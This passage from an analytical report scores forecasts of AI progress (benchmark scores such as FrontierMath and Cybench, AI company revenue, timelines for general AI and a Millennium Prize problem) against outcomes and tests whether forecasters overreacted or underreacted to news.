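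The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, and that happened too. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. But meaningful help for beginners was enough for a "high" rating, and they wrongly expected models not to provide it.

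#### Old starting points

Several of these errors began with outdated reference scores. The organisers added o3's scores a few weeks after the survey opened, but some respondents still reasoned from the old ones. On SWE-bench Verified, some of the lower forecasts started from 55% rather than the 71.7% reported for o3. The median forecast was still too high because other respondents expected models to solve almost every problem.

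The organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had tested o1 and found 45%. The median forecast was 62%, which proved 20 points too low. The same improvement in the odds of success from a start of 45% would lead to about 71%, so the outdated figure could explain roughly nine of those 20 points. Some respondents also expected companies to hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test, which Epoch AI thinks lowered their forecasts further.

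The revenue baseline was also out of date. The $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by the end of the year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, more than $11 billion short of the actual result. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold. Even respondents who expected advanced AI unusually soon underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

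#### What o3 did to the forecasts

The overall FrontierMath median was almost exactly right because it combined one group whose forecasts were too low with another whose forecasts were too high. The median among people who answered before o3 was announced was about 30 points below the eventual 40.7%, or roughly 11%. Binksmith and colleagues point out that o3's reported score of 24% passed that median before 2025 began. The median among people who answered after the announcement was about ten points too high, or roughly 51%.

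Forecasts rose by about 40 points after news that justified a rise of about 30. By the definition used for rational revision, that is an overreaction of around a third. The revision still reduced the error from 30 points to ten. Different people answered before and after the announcement, so some of the rise may reflect a change in who responded.

The announced score could also account for part of the overshoot. OpenAI's own tests put o3 at 24%, but Epoch AI, whose scores settled the question, later measured it at no more than 18.7%, so anyone who started from 24% started about five points too high. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review had also overshot in May 2025, expecting a score well above 50% and thinking 75% was not unreasonable.

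People could forecast the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 on both Metaculus and Manifold all year. The last recorded estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%, from 22 forecasters, but it is undated. Manifold's prices moved much more.

| Manifold reading | Traders | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved in January 2025 | 13 | 89% on a score of 30% or more |
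| Version closed on 12 February, apparently in 2025 | 14 | 59% on 50% or more; 12% on the correct band, 40–45% |
| Larger market, copy saved in October 2025 | 113 | 57% on less than 35%; 9% on the correct band |

Traders had most of their money on scores that were too high in February and on scores that were too low in the later reading. This looks like overreaction in both directions, though the February version had so few traders that one or two people could have set its prices.

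Epoch AI also compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, but the difference was well within chance. Respondents with shorter timelines didn't forecast 2025 better, perhaps because people with long timelines often agree with them about benchmarks and disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

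### Todd's scoring of the panel and other forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that almost everybody had expected too little. He is not a neutral judge, since he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, had argued in print that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and chose which forecasts to score. But he used published numbers and included his own misses.

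| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 |
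| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel's longer-range forecast for FrontierMath was further off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought AI would reach 90% by then, but it passed that mark more than three years early.

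Todd attributes part of his error to expecting scores to rise by fixed amounts. Low scores on such tests tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another will be far too low once scores start to climb. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected this, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he had given. In the other two, both about the kind of test that reasoning models had begun to master, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts is a small sample. Todd may have overshot on revenue, where his median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

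#### Forecasters who were too early

Some forecasts were too fast. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 when expectations were near their height, can be checked more exactly because it included numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that to about 75% after seeing data up to July. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories put the February figure at 75% or 84%.

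At 75% of the pace, a development the scenario placed 16 months after publication would arrive after about 21 months, so the scenario was about five months early on events of mid-2026. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest miss on record concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. People had solved one when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

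In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, researchers gave a median wait of 27 years for AI to solve a problem of this kind, which would be about 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the median date was about 2054, roughly four years later. Between the two surveys, OpenAI had released o1, whose main strength was mathematics. The figures are approximate and different people answered, but if the researchers had been responding to the news at all, the date should have moved earlier.

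Most of the other forecasters did better, though usually not by much. The table converts each forecast into an implied chance of a solution by the end of September 2026, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Forecast | Made in | Stated | Implied chance by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 4% |
| Todd | About August 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |
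| Median LEAP expert | Summer 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | 27% before 2030 | 8% |
| Manifold, market to 2050 | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 | 10% |
| Manifold, market to 2100 | July 2025 | 55% before 2030 | 19% |

LEAP's criteria are easier to meet because they also count substantial help from AI, while Metaculus requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Two Manifold markets, both titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, had nearly identical criteria and about 50 traders each, but their prices for the years before 2030 were 24 points apart in the same month. Although the higher price turned out closer to events, a gap that large shows that neither was a reliable forecast.

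LEAP's experts were also divided, with a quarter of them putting the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement from Google DeepMind that a team working with mathematicians was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as company talk. The problem was Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI, not DeepMind, announced a solution 20 months later. The experts who took the statement seriously seem to have been nearer the truth in this case.

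The Metaculus question shows that a forecast can barely change even when users can revise it on any day. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of August 2035 from 18 forecasters. In a copy saved in June 2026, the median was December 2035, from 17. During those ten months AI's best score on FrontierMath rose far above what most people had expected, yet the forecast moved four months later, roughly the change expected from the passing of time alone. The question runs until 2070, so under the site's default rule a forecast can stand for about four and a half years before Metaculus withdraws it. With only 17 forecasters and a question that may not resolve for decades, hardly anyone seems to have revised.

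Forecasters did better on a shorter-term question. On clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and no AI system solved one by then.

### Counting continuations and reversals

Forecasts of general AI cannot be scored against an outcome, but their successive medians can still be tested. Continued moves in the same direction suggest underreaction, and reversals suggest overreaction. The table covers every series with at least three dated readings or revisions and counts how often a move was followed by another in the same direction. When two readings come from almost the same time, as in spring 2023, the table counts only The Decoder's.

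| Series | Moves earlier | Moves later | Next move continued | Next move reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, 2020–2023 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Metaculus, general AI, 2022–2026 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI, 2016–2023 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour, 2016–2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025–2026 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

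Ten continuations and six reversals weakly suggest underreaction, but sixteen coin tosses would give ten or more heads about 23% of the time. The series also responded to the same news, so the sixteen cases are not independent. Grouped into periods, the record has about eight moves: to earlier dates in 2020, to later dates in 2021, to earlier dates three times between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, to slightly earlier dates by the start of 2025, to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. That sequence has three continuations and four reversals, so it shows no pattern.

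All four moves to a later date were followed by a move in the opposite direction at the next reading. Of the twelve moves to an earlier date that had a next reading, only two were, the moves after GPT-3 in 2020 and at the start of 2025. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI climbed back to 2047, then dropped below its post-GPT-3 level within a year or so. The post-GPT-3 drop had looked like an overreaction in 2021, but forecasts in 2022 suggested it had been too small.

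Median forecast dates should drift later when nothing happens, so 17 moves earlier against four later is more surprising than it looks. Grouped into periods, the count is six earlier and two later, and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided towards earlier dates about one time in seven. This suggests that forecasters' initial dates were too late and that they corrected them in steps, but it is far from proof. More recent forecasts could also be wrong, because the medians can reverse direction until the event happens.

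Augenblick and Rabin's movement test adds almost nothing, because so few of the published forecasts are probabilities for a fixed date. The forecast probability of general AI by mid-2040 went roughly from 30% to 50% to 75%, a total movement of 0.10, while Augenblick and Rabin ask for about 3 across a set of forecasts.

The people who revised quickly were not reliably the most accurate on the settled questions. Respondents who had seen o3 were much closer on FrontierMath than those who had not, but Manifold's traders revised faster than anybody and were on the wrong side of the same question twice. Accuracy went with expecting rapid progress more often than with revising quickly. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' AI forecasts stayed well above the superforecasters' throughout. Neither group revised much, and the experts were more accurate because they started higher.

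### The case for hype

One argument that the fast movers were excited rather than informed is that they later reversed themselves. Metaculus users undid most of their post-GPT-3 revision for no clear reason. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overshot after o3, and the crowd that expected AGI soonest in early 2025 had pushed its dates back by the end of the year.

Forecasters who moved their dates later in 2025 had to move them earlier again in 2026, so the sceptical revisions lasted no better than the excited ones. Sources that took only occasional snapshots avoided most of these swings because they didn't ask for new forecasts in between, but that did not make them accurate. For example, the researchers' date for a major mathematical result seems to have been about 28 years too late.

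It is harder to rule out that new entrants caused the jumps. The people who joined one Metaculus question after the papers of April 2022 could have set its median on their own, and the AI Digest respondents followed AI news closely enough to read a newsletter about it. Nobody has published forecasts for the same Metaculus users before and after a release, so the share of each jump that came from newcomers is unknown. Newcomers are probably not the whole explanation, because researchers, whom AI Impacts had to invite, moved their HLMI date by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and LEAP's matched respondents moved in the same direction in 2026.

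The most serious objection is that benchmark scores have risen faster than most other measures of progress. Prieto's results already showed this in 2023, when AI improved faster on tests than forecasters expected and most other measures grew more slowly than expected. AI companies train their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise the SWE-bench score, and that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real AI research. If forecasters moved their AGI dates because of such scores, they may have been relying on accurate measurements that are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

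Economic data give this objection some support. Todd finds no large effect of AI on national output or employment so far. In McKinsey's annual survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Many firms were still looking for company-wide gains to match those of their individual workers. The public was also less worried than the AI Digest respondents had expected.

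The absence of large effects on output or jobs by 2026 is not a failed forecast, because most forecasters had not predicted them. The economic predictions they did make were usually too low. AI revenue in 2025 was almost twice the forecast, and the use of AI at work exceeded predictions by a smaller margin. Revenue shows only what customers are willing to pay, and a company can spend heavily on a tool that never improves its results. Still, the revenue figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the forecasters who revised quickly were reacting to test scores alone.

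The next set of tournament questions, which resolve in 2030, will test the economic forecasts. The questions cover labor force participation in rich countries, US spending on computer research, and whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists.
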